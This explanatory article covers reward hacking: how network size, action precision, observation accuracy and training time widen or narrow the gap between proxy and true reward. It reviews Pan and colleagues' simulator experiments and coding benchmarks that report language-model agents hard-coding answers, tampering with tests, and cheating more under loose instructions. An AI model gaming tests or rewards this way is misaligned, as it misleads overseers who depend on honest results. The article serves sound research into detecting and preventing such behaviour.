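# How an agent's capability affects the gap between proxy and true reward

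## What do proxy reward, true reward and capability mean?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number, called the reward, that grades the result, and adjusts itself to make highly rewarded actions more likely. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, which in current systems is usually a neural network.

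What people want from an agent is often hard to compute. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, give the example of a recommender system that should improve its users' well-being. Well-being is difficult to measure, so engineers train the system on clicks or watch time. Clicks and watch time are the proxy reward, the imperfect measure that the agent learns to maximise. The users' well-being is the true reward, which the designers use to judge the agent where they can measure it, but not to train it. The gap is the difference between how well an agent does on the proxy reward and on the true reward. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward through behaviour that does not serve the true reward, or that harms it.

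More capable agents are better at finding high-scoring behaviour. In experiments since 2022, some of them scored higher on the proxy but worse on the true reward, while others came closer to what their designers wanted. These results differ partly because researchers measure the gap between proxy and true reward in different ways.

### The highway merge

Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated highway and an on-ramp. A standard model of human driving controls most of the cars, and the policy controls one that is about to merge from the ramp. The policy sets that car's acceleration based on the position and velocity of the car and its neighbours. The designers want a short mean commute (the study's full objective also penalises acceleration), but the agent trains on mean velocity. A merging car slows the much larger number of cars on the main road, so a policy can raise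 the mean velocity by stopping its own car on the ramp and leaving the passengers stuck, even though both objectives seem to favour free-flowing traffic. In the experiments, larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, while small ones merged.

In an invented example, twenty cars have one kilometre to drive, and the proxy averages their velocities over the time the moving cars need to pass.

| Invented figures | Car merges | Car stops, commute of 100 s | Car stops, commute of 300 s |
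|---|---|---|---|
| Velocities | 20 cars at 25 m/s | 19 cars at 28 m/s, one at 0 | 19 cars at 28 m/s, one at 0 |
| Mean velocity (proxy) | 25 m/s | 26.6 m/s | 26.6 m/s |
| Mean commute (true goal) | 40 s | 38.9 s | 48.9 s |

With the car stopped, the mean velocity is 19 × 28 / 20 = 26.6 m/s. The 19 moving cars take 1,000 / 28 = 35.7 s each. If the stopped car's whole commute counts as 300 s, the mean is (19 × 35.7 + 300) / 20, or about 49 s. The proxy rose by 6%, and the average commute lengthened by 22%.

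The middle column shows that stopping the car can slightly improve the true goal. If its commute took only 100 s, the other 19 cars would save more time than it lost. Above about 121 s, stopping the car makes the true goal worse. Velocity cannot fall below zero, so a car that waits for an hour lowers this proxy no more than a car that waits for two minutes. The longer wait adds to the commute time, but the agent's training signal doesn't measure that.

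### Three kinds of misspecification

Pan and colleagues sort faulty proxies by how they depart from the true reward:

- Misweighting: the proxy contains the right considerations in the wrong proportions. A city wants short commutes and gentle acceleration, to limit carbon emissions, but penalises acceleration too little.
- Ontological misspecification: the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same concept. Mean velocity replaces mean commute time, as in the highway merge.
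- Scope misspecification: the proxy covers only part of the area or period that matters. A city monitors velocity on its highways alone, and the congestion moves to local streets.

The categories describe the designers' mistake, but the amount of harm also depends on how well the agent can exploit that mistake.

### Goodhart's law

The general observation is older than machine learning. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The familiar version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with that wording and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. In machine learning, OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes proxies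 as often necessary because the real objective is costly to check, but advises against optimising them too much.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a point past which further optimisation of a proxy is "ineffective or harmful". These are different outcomes, but writers on the subject often treat them as the same.

The gap can widen while the true reward is still rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a simple case in which the proxy equals the true reward plus independent random noise. If both follow normal distributions with mean zero, then among outputs with a given proxy score the expected true reward is

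proxy score × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)).

Suppose that the noise has a third of the variance of the true reward, so the fraction is 3/4. Selecting outputs with a proxy score of 4 then yields an expected true reward of 3, and selecting outputs with a score of 8 yields 6. The shortfall between the proxy score and the expected true reward doubles from 1 to 2, but the designers are still better off with the higher score because the expected true reward also rises.

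The true reward can instead fall, as it does with the 300-second commute. Gao and colleagues observed this with language models. They optimised the models' outputs against a reward model, which is a neural network trained on comparisons to predict which of two outputs a judge would prefer. A larger, fixed reward model, called the gold reward, replaced human judges and served as the true reward. The gold reward first rose and then fell while the proxy kept rising. Raising the proxy beyond that peak is called overoptimisation. Normally distributed noise cannot cause such a fall on its own, because the fraction above is never negative, so a falling true reward points to another fault in the proxy.

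Majka and El-Mhamdi give names to these cases. Goodhart's law is "benign" when the proxy loses its correlation with the goal at high scores but the goal still rises to its maximum. It is "weak" when the expected goal stays below some ceiling short of the maximum, and "strong" when the expected goal falls to its minimum. These terms are not yet standard. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), "strong" means that proxy and goal correlate negatively among the highest proxy scores, which is a less drastic condition. The difference between the cases still matters a great deal in practice. If the true reward is still rising, more optimisation is worthwhile and the designers need only discount the score, but if it is falling, they should have stopped earlier.

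### How studies measure the gap

Pan and colleagues plot proxy and true reward against the size of the policy network. The two rewards can have different units, such as metres per second and seconds, so subtracting one from the other would make no sense. Instead, the plots show whether the curves separate and whether the true reward falls.

Gao and colleagues could subtract the gold reward from the proxy reward because they put both on a common scale. They set the starting policy's average score to zero, gave the gold scores a variance of one, and recalibrated the proxy to match. Two quantities can be read from their results. The shortfall is how far the gold reward lies below what the proxy predicted, and the fall from the peak is how far the gold reward has dropped below its own best value. A run can have a large shortfall even if its gold reward has never dropped.

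*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses two sets of tests to measure the gap in agents that write software. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. Held-out tests, which the agent never sees, combine the same features as a real user would. The gap is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate. In one case, a database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 percentage points.

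Another approach is to count the runs in which an agent cheats. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, placed agents in a folder with a programming problem and its test files. They used language-model judges, a check for edited files and human review to find runs in which an agent had hard-coded the answers or tampered with the tests. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, removed most of the need for judgement. They altered the tests to contradict the specification and told the agents to follow the specification. An agent can pass only by violating the specification, so its cheating rate is the share of these tasks that it passes.

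The gap between visible and held-out test scores can shrink while the cheating rate rises. In an invented example, a weaker agent passes 95% of visible tests and 55% of held-out tests, and cheats in 2 runs out of 100. A stronger agent passes 98% and 88%, and cheats in 8 runs out of 100. The gap has shrunk from 40 points to 10, but the cheating rate has quadrupled. The gap depends mostly on how well the agent builds software when it tries, and the cheating rate depends mostly on how often it stops trying. Something like this may explain why Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models, while Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more.

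The measures can also classify the same run differently. Zhao and colleagues judged that the database program above was not a deliberate cheat. The agent had written a separate routine for each feature, and the routines could not share information when a query combined them. By contrast, Gabor and colleagues found three runs in which Anthropic's Claude Code passed both visible and held-out tests with a rule of thumb that did not solve the problem in general, which a held-out score would miss. Some of its attempts at hard-coding answers failed even the visible tests, so a study that looked only at passing solutions would miss them.

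The "true" reward in an experiment is also a measure that someone chose. Held-out tests are finite, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a small gap does not prove a program correct. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the judge's labels and what people intend. The measured gap is therefore between the proxy and a better measure, and how far that better measure is from what the designers want remains unknown.

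### Capability and its factors

Capability here means whatever determines the range of policies that an agent can find and carry out. Pan and colleagues use the term "optimization power" for nearly the same thing, and they vary four factors:

- Model size is the number of adjustable parameters in the network. A larger network can represent more complicated policies.
- Action resolution is how finely the agent can set its actions. Pan and colleagues rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 1 m/s², an intended acceleration of 0.3 becomes 0; with a step of 0.1 it goes through unchanged.
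- Observation fidelity is how accurately the agent's observations report the state of its environment. In their simulated epidemic the agent receives test results, never the true number of infections, so more testing gives it a clearer picture.
- Training time is the number of steps for which the agent trains.

Later work on language models adds search, the effort put into generating many candidate answers after training and choosing among them. Gao and colleagues vary the number of candidates, and Zhao and colleagues vary the search strategy and the number of search steps.

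None of these is the same as competence. Pan and colleagues caution that a larger network does not always make a more capable agent. The problem is worse with commercial language models, because outside researchers can seldom vary one factor while holding the others fixed. They use a general score instead. Zhao and colleagues rank models by MMLU, a multiple-choice examination across many subjects, and Gabor and colleagues rank them by the share of their programming problems that each model solves. Such a score reflects model size, training data and training method together, so we cannot tell from a trend across models which of them is responsible.

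Optimisation pressure is a narrower notion than capability. It means how strongly training or search optimises the proxy. Researchers measure it by the number of training steps, the number of outputs compared, or the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which measures how far a trained policy's outputs have moved from the starting policy's. To compute the divergence, they sample outputs from the trained policy. For each output, they divide its probability under the trained policy by its probability under the starting policy, then take the logarithm. The average of these logarithms is the KL divergence. An unchanged policy has a divergence of zero. A policy that used to split evenly between two answers and now always gives the same one has a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

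Best-of-n draws n outputs and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Its KL divergence is given by an exact formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n, so keeping the best of 1,000 outputs comes to about 6 nats. KL divergence measures only how far the policy has moved, whatever the direction. As Gao and colleagues point out, a policy can build up a large divergence through changes that affect neither reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, which makes it a poor measure for comparing methods, though it is a fair one within a single method.

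### Ability and disposition

An agent may be able to exploit a faulty reward and still not do so. This distinction hardly matters for the merging car, because its policy is trained only to increase the proxy reward, and training reinforces any behaviour it finds that does so. The distinction matters more for language models, which already have broad skills and respond to instructions.

Capability includes more than one ability. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates how soon a model discovers a bias in its grader from how far it then exploits that bias. Discovery ranged from training step 68 to step 478, depending on the bias. How far the model then exploited a bias depended on whether it could produce the pattern the grader favoured.

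A model's disposition to cheat can change without its ability changing. Zhong and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the same impossible programming tasks under differently worded instructions, all of which forbade it to modify the tests. It cheated on as many as 92% of the tasks under looser wording, but on only 1% when told to stop and report any flawed test. The wording made no statistically significant difference to performance on the ordinary tasks, so the strict instruction had not made the model less able. The same strict wording reduced cheating by o3, another OpenAI model, only to 33%, which suggests that models of broadly similar skill can differ considerably in how readily they take a shortcut.

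Training can suppress reward hacking without removing the ability to hack, so a low hacking rate is weak evidence that a model cannot do it. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model learned to hack a faulty proxy reward and then trained on the true reward for 80 steps, after which it almost stopped hacking. When the researchers restored the proxy, the model returned to sustained hacking in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

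A model's disposition may also be broader than any one trick. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines reward-seeking as adapting behaviour to whatever the model believes is rewarded, and reward hacking as one specific strategy for getting reward. A model could in principle learn a narrow hack without becoming more reward-seeking in general. The paper tested two models trained on reward hacking, and both responded more strongly than their unmodified originals to altered beliefs about what the grader rewards. In these cases, learning to hack went along with more general reward-seeking, but two models are a small sample.

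## Do larger networks earn less true reward?

In 2022, Pan and colleagues ran the first systematic experiment on this question. Earlier researchers had mostly reported single cases of reward hacking, such as an agent that learned to hit the ball back and forth in the video game Pong instead of winning the point. Pan and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on nine faulty proxies in four simulators and compared how the proxy reward and the true reward changed with network size. The true reward fell as network size increased in five of the nine cases, and in four of those five it fell suddenly.

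### The four simulators

The traffic simulator has two road layouts, the highway merge and a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then to one. In the bottleneck, 10 to 20 simulated human drivers share the road with one to four cars controlled by the policy. The simulated humans drive as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car in front.

The COVID simulator models an epidemic in a population based on data from Austin, Texas. Each person is susceptible, exposed, infected or recovered. The policy controls social-distancing rules with five levels of severity, and can raise, lower or keep the current level. Stricter rules improve public health but hurt the economy.

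In the glucose simulator, the policy gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes who eats meals and wears a sensor with noisy readings. Every five minutes, the policy chooses a dose based on the last four hours of readings and doses. The fourth simulator is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and scores points by destroying enemies. The policy receives the screen's raw pixels and picks one of 18 actions.

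Pan and colleagues trained the traffic and COVID agents with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how far the policy can change in one update. For glucose they used SAC (soft actor-critic), which adds a bonus for varied actions. For Riverraid they used IMPALA, which trains one learner on experience from many copies of the game running in parallel.

All three algorithms train two networks: an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. Pan and colleagues varied the width and depth of both, but always kept the two the same size. Depending on the simulator, the largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. Because the actor and the critic grew together, the results don't show which of them mattered. A larger actor may have had better estimates to learn from because its critic was larger too.

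### Results for the nine proxies

| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Kind of fault | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | – |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Velocity replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Velocity counts only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
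| COVID | Too small a penalty for harm to health | Misweighting | No | – |
| COVID | No political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | – |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | – |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in one of the four misweighting cases, three of the four ontological cases and the only scope case. This could mean that using the wrong quantity is more dangerous than using the right quantities in the wrong proportions, but there are too few cases to tell. If four of the eight misweighting and ontological proxies were picked at random to fail, three or more of them would be ontological in 17 out of 70 possible arrangements, or about 24% of the time.

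The boundaries between the categories are also debatable. Leaving out political cost is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so someone could reasonably call that proxy misweighted. The count would then be two failures out of five for misweighting and two out of three for ontological faults.

The failures also cluster by simulator. Traffic produced three of the five failures and three of the four sudden ones, while Riverraid produced none. The three traffic failures are not independent confirmations, because their proxies share the same simulated drivers and training algorithm.

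Pan and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their conference paper that more capable agents "typically" get a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. In the preprint they wrote "often", which better fits five cases out of nine. The five-in-nine figure doesn't estimate how often faulty rewards go wrong in practice, because they designed the proxies themselves to study reward hacking.

### Earlier restrictions in the epidemic

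The COVID proxy that failed combines the number of infections with the severity of the restrictions. The true reward also includes a political cost. Pan and colleagues found that the larger network tightened restrictions sooner than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so it did well on everything the proxy measured.

Early action works because epidemics grow exponentially. In a hypothetical example, infections double every week without restrictions and halve every week with them. A late policy imposes restrictions at 800 cases and lifts them at 50, so it alternates between four weeks without restrictions and four weeks with them. An early policy imposes them at 100 cases and lifts them at 50, so it alternates every week. Both policies restrict people half of the time, but the late one averages about 270 cases and the early one about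 72. A network that learns to react sooner can therefore reduce infections without restricting people for longer overall.

The early policy also requires people to keep their distance when there are only 100 cases and few visible signs of an epidemic. Pan and colleagues argue that such orders may cause public unrest, the harm that the proxy leaves out. Smaller networks avoided much of this harm only because they reacted late.

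Whether this should count as a failure is debatable. The car that stops on the ramp leaves its passengers stuck, which nobody designing a road system would want. But the larger COVID policy protected hospitals with fewer restrictions on average, which many public health officials would welcome. Its true reward is lower because the researchers included a penalty for political discontent. With a smaller penalty, the same policy could have earned more true reward than the smaller network's policy.

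### More insulin for the patient

In the glucose simulator, the proxy is a medical risk measure that reflects how likely the patient is to have an acute episode of low blood sugar. The true reward is based on the expected cost of treatment, including insulin and emergency department visits, for a patient who has to choose the cheapest plan. Larger networks reduced the risk more than smaller ones did, but they used more insulin to do it.

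Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. The change in the patient's costs is therefore

0.32 × extra units of insulin − 1,350 × emergency visits avoided.

At $0.32 per unit of insulin, avoiding one $1,350 visit pays for about 4,219 units. If a larger network gives the patient 10 more units a day, the extra insulin costs $1,168 a year and saves money only if it prevents at least one visit every 422 days, or roughly every 14 months. In the experiment, the extra insulin cost more than the avoided visits saved, so the true reward fell. The fall was gradual, and this is the only one of the five failures that Pan and colleagues did not classify as a phase transition.

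The result depends on the prices of insulin and of a visit. If insulin cost $0.10 a unit, one avoided visit would pay for 13,500 units, and the larger networks might have been cheaper even if they behaved the same way.

The answer also depends on whose interests define the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a version of the same simulator with the roles reversed, so the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin and the true reward measures the patient's health. In one of its examples, a policy that tended to give slightly less insulin at each step left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. If Pan and colleagues had used health as the true reward, their larger networks would have improved it, and the count of failures would drop from five to four.

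### Cases in which larger networks did no harm

In the other four cases, the true reward did not fall as the networks grew. The most informative case is a Riverraid proxy that rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, which Pan and colleagues called a "pacifist run". The true reward was the ordinary game score. This looks like a bad proxy, because a player normally scores by shooting enemies.

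Larger networks nevertheless did better on both the proxy and the true reward because they steered more skilfully. This let them shoot less and survive much longer, and the plane earned points for each checkpoint it passed.

Some agents did cheat on the same proxy by exploiting a simulator bug that halted the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running. The plane then survived without shooting or moving. Pan and colleagues do not link this behavior to network size. An average across networks can therefore show no harm from size even when individual agents hack the reward.

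The other three harmless cases are all misweightings: acceleration in traffic, health in the epidemic and smooth movement in Riverraid. They may be harmless because an underweighted goal still adds to the proxy reward, so a more skilful policy may improve on all the goals at once. Suppose that the true reward is a + b and the proxy is a + 0.2b. A small network achieves a = 5 and b = 5, for a proxy reward of 6 and a true reward of 10. A larger network that reaches a = 7 and b = 6 raises the proxy to 8.2 and the true reward to 13. But if it can also reach a = 9 and b = 0, the proxy rises to 9, and the agent will prefer this even though the true reward falls to 9. Whether a larger network does harm then depends on whether the environment allows such a trade-off and whether training finds it. Something like this probably happened with the lane-changing proxy.

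A proxy that causes no harm as networks get larger may still be unsafe in other respects. When Pan and colleagues instead varied the training time on a Riverraid proxy that underweighted smooth movement, longer training eventually lowered the true reward.

### Correlation between the two rewards

To test whether the proxies that failed had little connection to the true reward, Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two rewards across repeated episodes with the same policy. They did this for policies early in training and for the trained policies with the highest proxy reward. In most cases the correlation was strongly positive, and reward hacking still happened. The exception was the highway merge, where the correlation was negative.

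A positive correlation within one policy's episodes is not evidence of what happens when a different policy replaces it. In the invented figures below, each network has three episodes, which differ only by luck.

| Invented figures | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, proxy | 10 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| Small network, true reward | 20 | 21 | 22 | 21 |
| Large network, proxy | 15 | 16 | 17 | 16 |
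| Large network, true reward | 12 | 13 | 14 | 13 |

For each network, the proxy and true rewards are perfectly correlated across episodes, so both are higher in a lucky episode. But switching from the small network to the large one raises the average proxy reward by 5 and lowers the average true reward by 8. A designer who tested the proxy only on the small network would have found no flaw in it.

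Laidlaw and colleagues built their definition of reward hacking on this observation. Their definition uses a "base policy" that represents ordinary behaviour, such as that of a typical human driver. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking happens when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the merge simulator, velocity and commute time correlate under human-like driving, but the correlation breaks down when a car stops indefinitely on the ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do.

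The correlation therefore depends on the behaviour as well as the proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) show in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that a correlation measured under the reference policy (their term for the base policy) does not restrict the true reward in situations that policy never reaches, where it could be arbitrarily bad. If larger networks are better at reaching unusual situations with a high proxy reward, a good correlation under ordinary behaviour gives the designers little protection.

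Pan and colleagues define failure by comparing larger networks with smaller ones, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues compare a trained policy with a fixed baseline. A large network could do worse than a medium-sized one and still beat the human-like driver. In that case, its designers would have done better to stop at the medium size, but they would still have gained from training the agent.

### How sharp are the phase transitions?

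Pan and colleagues use the term phase transition for a capability threshold at which the proxy reward rises rapidly, the true reward drops rapidly, and the agent's behaviour changes qualitatively. They marked a threshold wherever they saw a sudden drop on their plots of reward against network size. Their definition doesn't specify how large the drop must be or how narrow the range of sizes. They also found that the policies' behaviour typically changed at the same point, as it did in the highway merge.

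The plots are based on a modest number of policies. For a later test of anomaly detectors, Pan and colleagues assembled sets of traffic and COVID policies of different sizes, with between 10 and 23 policies in each set. They averaged each policy's true reward over 5 simulated episodes in traffic and 32 in COVID. This reduces the effect of luck within the simulation, such as where the other cars are, but not luck in training. A network starts with random parameters and explores at random, so two networks of the same size can learn different strategies. Researchers usually address this by training each size several times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine these random choices. Pan and colleagues don't mention doing this in their description of the evaluation.

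Luck in training could make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose that five networks of increasing size have a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% chance of discovering a harmful strategy in each training run. Each run either finds the strategy or doesn't, so with one run per size there is a 57% chance that the plot shows a single clean step, with good behaviour at every size below it and bad behaviour at every size above. With more sizes, a clean step is less likely to appear by chance, because good and bad policies would be mixed around the threshold.

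Laidlaw and colleagues' results help here because they trained every setting with five seeds. They kept network size fixed and varied a penalty for departing from the base policy's behaviour. The table gives their results in the merge simulator for three neighbouring strengths of one version of this penalty. For comparison, the base policy's true reward is −2,280.

| Strength of the penalty | Median true reward, five seeds | Standard deviation |
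|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | −54,350 | 2,810 |
| 0.00002 | −1,350 | 30,280 |
| 0.00004 | −1,150 | 60 |

With the weakest penalty all five runs did very badly, and with the strongest all five did well. In between, the median run did well but the standard deviation was very large, which is roughly what one would see if two of the five runs had blocked the ramp and three had not. This supports part of the claim about phase transitions, namely that the simulator has two very different outcomes and a small change in the training conditions can move an agent from one to the other. It also shows that a single run near the threshold is unreliable evidence, since the outcome can depend on the seed. But the experiment varied the penalty, so it doesn't show that the change with network size is equally abrupt.

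Training settings are another possible cause. Pan and colleagues took most of their settings from each simulator's original code where it supplied them, except for the learning rate (how much each update changes the network) and the network size. Settings that suit one network size may not suit another, so a small network might train badly and fail to discover a strategy it could have carried out. This is plausible for the highway merge, because stopping a car is simple enough for a very small network to learn. The larger networks were probably better at discovering that stopping raises the proxy reward, which depends on the training method as well as the number of parameters. This explanation is less clearly plausible for the epidemic, where the policy has to recognise the start of an outbreak from incomplete test results.

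If the transitions are real, they make it hard to predict reward hacking from trends. Designers who test a series of small networks below the threshold see one kind of behaviour, and the rewards those networks earn give little information about a strategy that none of them has found.

Pan and colleagues therefore proposed a detection task called Polynomaly, in which a detector compares an unknown policy with a trusted, moderately performing one to decide whether the unknown policy is harmful. They tested three simple detectors, which measure how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, on five sets of policies. A detector's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 45% to 89%, and every detector scored below 60% on at least one set.

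### Later work in the same simulators

No later study appears to have repeated the comparison of network sizes in these simulators. Laidlaw and colleagues came closest, reusing the traffic, COVID and glucose simulators, but they trained only one size of network in each. They used four layers of 512 units for traffic, two layers of 128 units for COVID, and a recurrent network (one that carries information forward from earlier steps) with three layers of 64 units for glucose.

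They found that the hacking itself recurs reliably. The table shows the median true reward over five seeds, where higher is better. The scales differ between simulators, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Simulator | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
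| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

The base policies imitate existing controllers: a standard model of human driving, a mixture of real and hand-written government strategies, and a conventional insulin controller. In all three simulators, training on the proxy produced a policy much worse than the base policy. Networks trained on the true reward beat the base policy each time (last column), so the poor results can't be explained by networks too weak for the task.

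These runs confirm that the proxies are exploitable, but they are weaker evidence about how easily exploitation arises. Laidlaw and colleagues say that they chose their settings mainly so that the agent would optimise the proxy properly and hacking would occur when no penalty was applied. This was sensible because they were testing ways to prevent hacking, but it makes the frequency of hacking in their runs a poor guide to its frequency under ordinary settings. They also started the traffic, COVID and glucose policies from the base policy, so those agents began with a competent strategy.

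Liu and colleagues continued this line of research in 2026 with experiments in five reward-hacking environments, which again compared training methods. Outside these simulators, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* reports a size threshold for reward hacking in language models that write code, but those models differ too much from these small networks for the result to count as a replication.

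A simple, direct test would be to train ten networks at each of ten sizes on the same proxy, with the learning rate tuned for each size, and report how many networks of each size adopt the harmful strategy. If the share jumped from near zero to near one between neighbouring sizes, the phase transition would be a property of network size. If it rose slowly, the sudden drops in the original plots would be partly due to chance.

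## What do finer actions and clearer observations change?

Besides network size, Pan and colleagues varied how precisely an agent could act and how accurately it could observe its surroundings. In both experiments, the more capable agents earned less true reward while their proxy reward stayed about the same, so designers who looked only at proxy scores would have missed the decline. Each experiment used one simulator and one faulty proxy, so the evidence is much more limited than for network size.

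### Finer accelerations in traffic

In the traffic simulator, Pan and colleagues kept the network size constant and varied how finely they rounded each acceleration. With finer rounding, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant and the true reward fell.

In principle, finer steps should allow a higher proxy reward. Every multiple of 1 m/s² is also a multiple of 0.1 m/s², so an agent with the smaller step can copy anything that an agent with the larger step does. But the extra precision may raise the proxy reward very little, because small changes in the action barely alter the value of a smooth function near its peak. The same changes can greatly alter the true reward if it peaks elsewhere.

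In an invented example, a car chooses an acceleration a. The proxy reward is 10 − (a − 0.3)² and the true reward is 10 − 4a. If the car can choose only whole numbers, the proxy reward is highest at a = 0, where it is 9.91 and the true reward is 10. If the car can choose in steps of 0.1, it can maximize the proxy reward with a = 0.3. The proxy reward then rises to 10, a gain of less than 1%, and the true reward falls to 8.8, a loss of 12%.

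Coarse actions protect the true reward only in some cases. If the proxy peaked at 0.7 instead, the agent with the large step would round up to 1 and earn a true reward of 6, while the agent with the small step would choose 0.7 and earn 7.2. Finer control would then improve both rewards. Pan and colleagues found one case in which finer control did harm, which isn't enough to show how common such harm is.

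### More testing in the epidemic

To vary observation fidelity, Pan and colleagues increased the rate of random testing in the COVID simulator, again using the proxy that leaves out political cost. With more testing, the agent earned a similar proxy reward and a slightly lower true reward.

A policy with few tests will often miss the start of an outbreak that a policy with many tests would detect. Suppose that 0.5% of the population is infected. If the city tests 200 people at random, it expects one positive result but has a 37% chance of finding none. If it tests 2,000 people, it expects ten, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 20,000.

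A better-informed policy may impose restrictions earlier, which was also how the larger networks lost true reward in this simulator. This explanation is plausible, but the reward figures alone don't confirm it. The fall in true reward was also small enough that it could be due to luck in training.

The experiments on actions and observations only partly support Pan and colleagues' general claim that more capable agents gain proxy reward at the expense of true reward. The agents moved between policies with about the same proxy reward but different true rewards.

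### Why better information can lower the true reward

It may seem odd that an agent could do worse because it knows more. Free information never lowers the amount of reward that an ideal maximiser can expect, because it can always ignore the information and act as it would have done without it. If P is the reward being maximised, a is an action and s is a signal that the agent observes, then

average over s of [max over a of E(P | a, s)] ≥ max over a of E(P | a).

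The left side is the agent's expected reward when it can choose a different action for each signal, and the right side is its expected reward when it must choose one action before seeing the signal. The inequality holds for whatever reward the agent maximises, so an agent trained on a proxy has this guarantee only for the proxy, not for the true reward.

A small example shows how the two can separate. The world is in state A or state B, each with probability one half, and the agent chooses between two actions:

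| Action | Proxy in A | Proxy in B | True reward in A | True reward in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky | 2 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Before acting, the agent sees a signal that matches the state with probability q, where q is at least 0.5. If the signal is A, the risky action has an expected proxy reward of 2q − 2(1 − q) = 4q − 2. This is more than the safe action's reward of 1 only when q is above 0.75. If the signal is B, the risky action has an expected proxy reward of 2 − 4q, which is never above zero, so the agent takes the safe action.

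Below q = 0.75, the agent always plays safe and earns 1 on both measures. Above 0.75, it plays risky whenever the signal is A, which is half the time. Its expected proxy reward is then ½(4q − 2) + ½(1) = 2q − 0.5, and its expected true reward is ½(−1) + ½(1) = 0.

| Accuracy of the signal (q) | Behaviour | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Always safe | 1.00 | 1 |
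| 0.74 | Always safe | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.76 | Risky when the signal says A | 1.02 | 0 |
| 0.90 | Risky when the signal says A | 1.30 | 0 |
| 1.00 | Risky when the signal says A | 1.50 | 0 |

When the signal's accuracy is below 0.75, the agent avoids the risky action only because it is too much of a gamble. As accuracy rises past 0.75, the agent starts taking that action. The proxy reward then rises smoothly from 1, gaining 2% by an accuracy of 0.76, but the true reward drops at once from 1 to 0.

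An epidemic involves many decisions, and each may change abruptly when the agent's information passes a certain threshold. If these thresholds differ, better testing would change the decisions one after another, so the average true reward could decline gradually. This would be consistent with the slight fall that Pan and colleagues found.

More information can also lower the true reward at first and then raise it. Suppose the risky action's true reward is 2 in state A and −4 in state B, with everything else unchanged. The agent still switches at q = 0.75, because the proxy is the same, and its true reward drops from 1 to 0.75. Above that point the true reward is 3q − 1.5, so it returns to 1 at q ≈ 0.83 and reaches 1.5 when the signal is perfect. The agent does worst with a moderately accurate signal, because it takes the risky action and is still wrong fairly often.

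Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy "unhackable" if increasing the proxy reward never lowers the true reward. They show that when the agent may use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, two rewards that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, which makes it useless for training. With almost any imperfect proxy, the proxy reward could therefore rise while the true reward falls. This doesn't mean that a particular improvement in the agent's sensors will cause that to happen.

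Trained networks are not ideal maximisers. A network may fail to learn how to use a better signal, or may learn more slowly because it has more to take into account, so even the guarantee for the proxy can fail in practice.

### Few other studies have varied these factors

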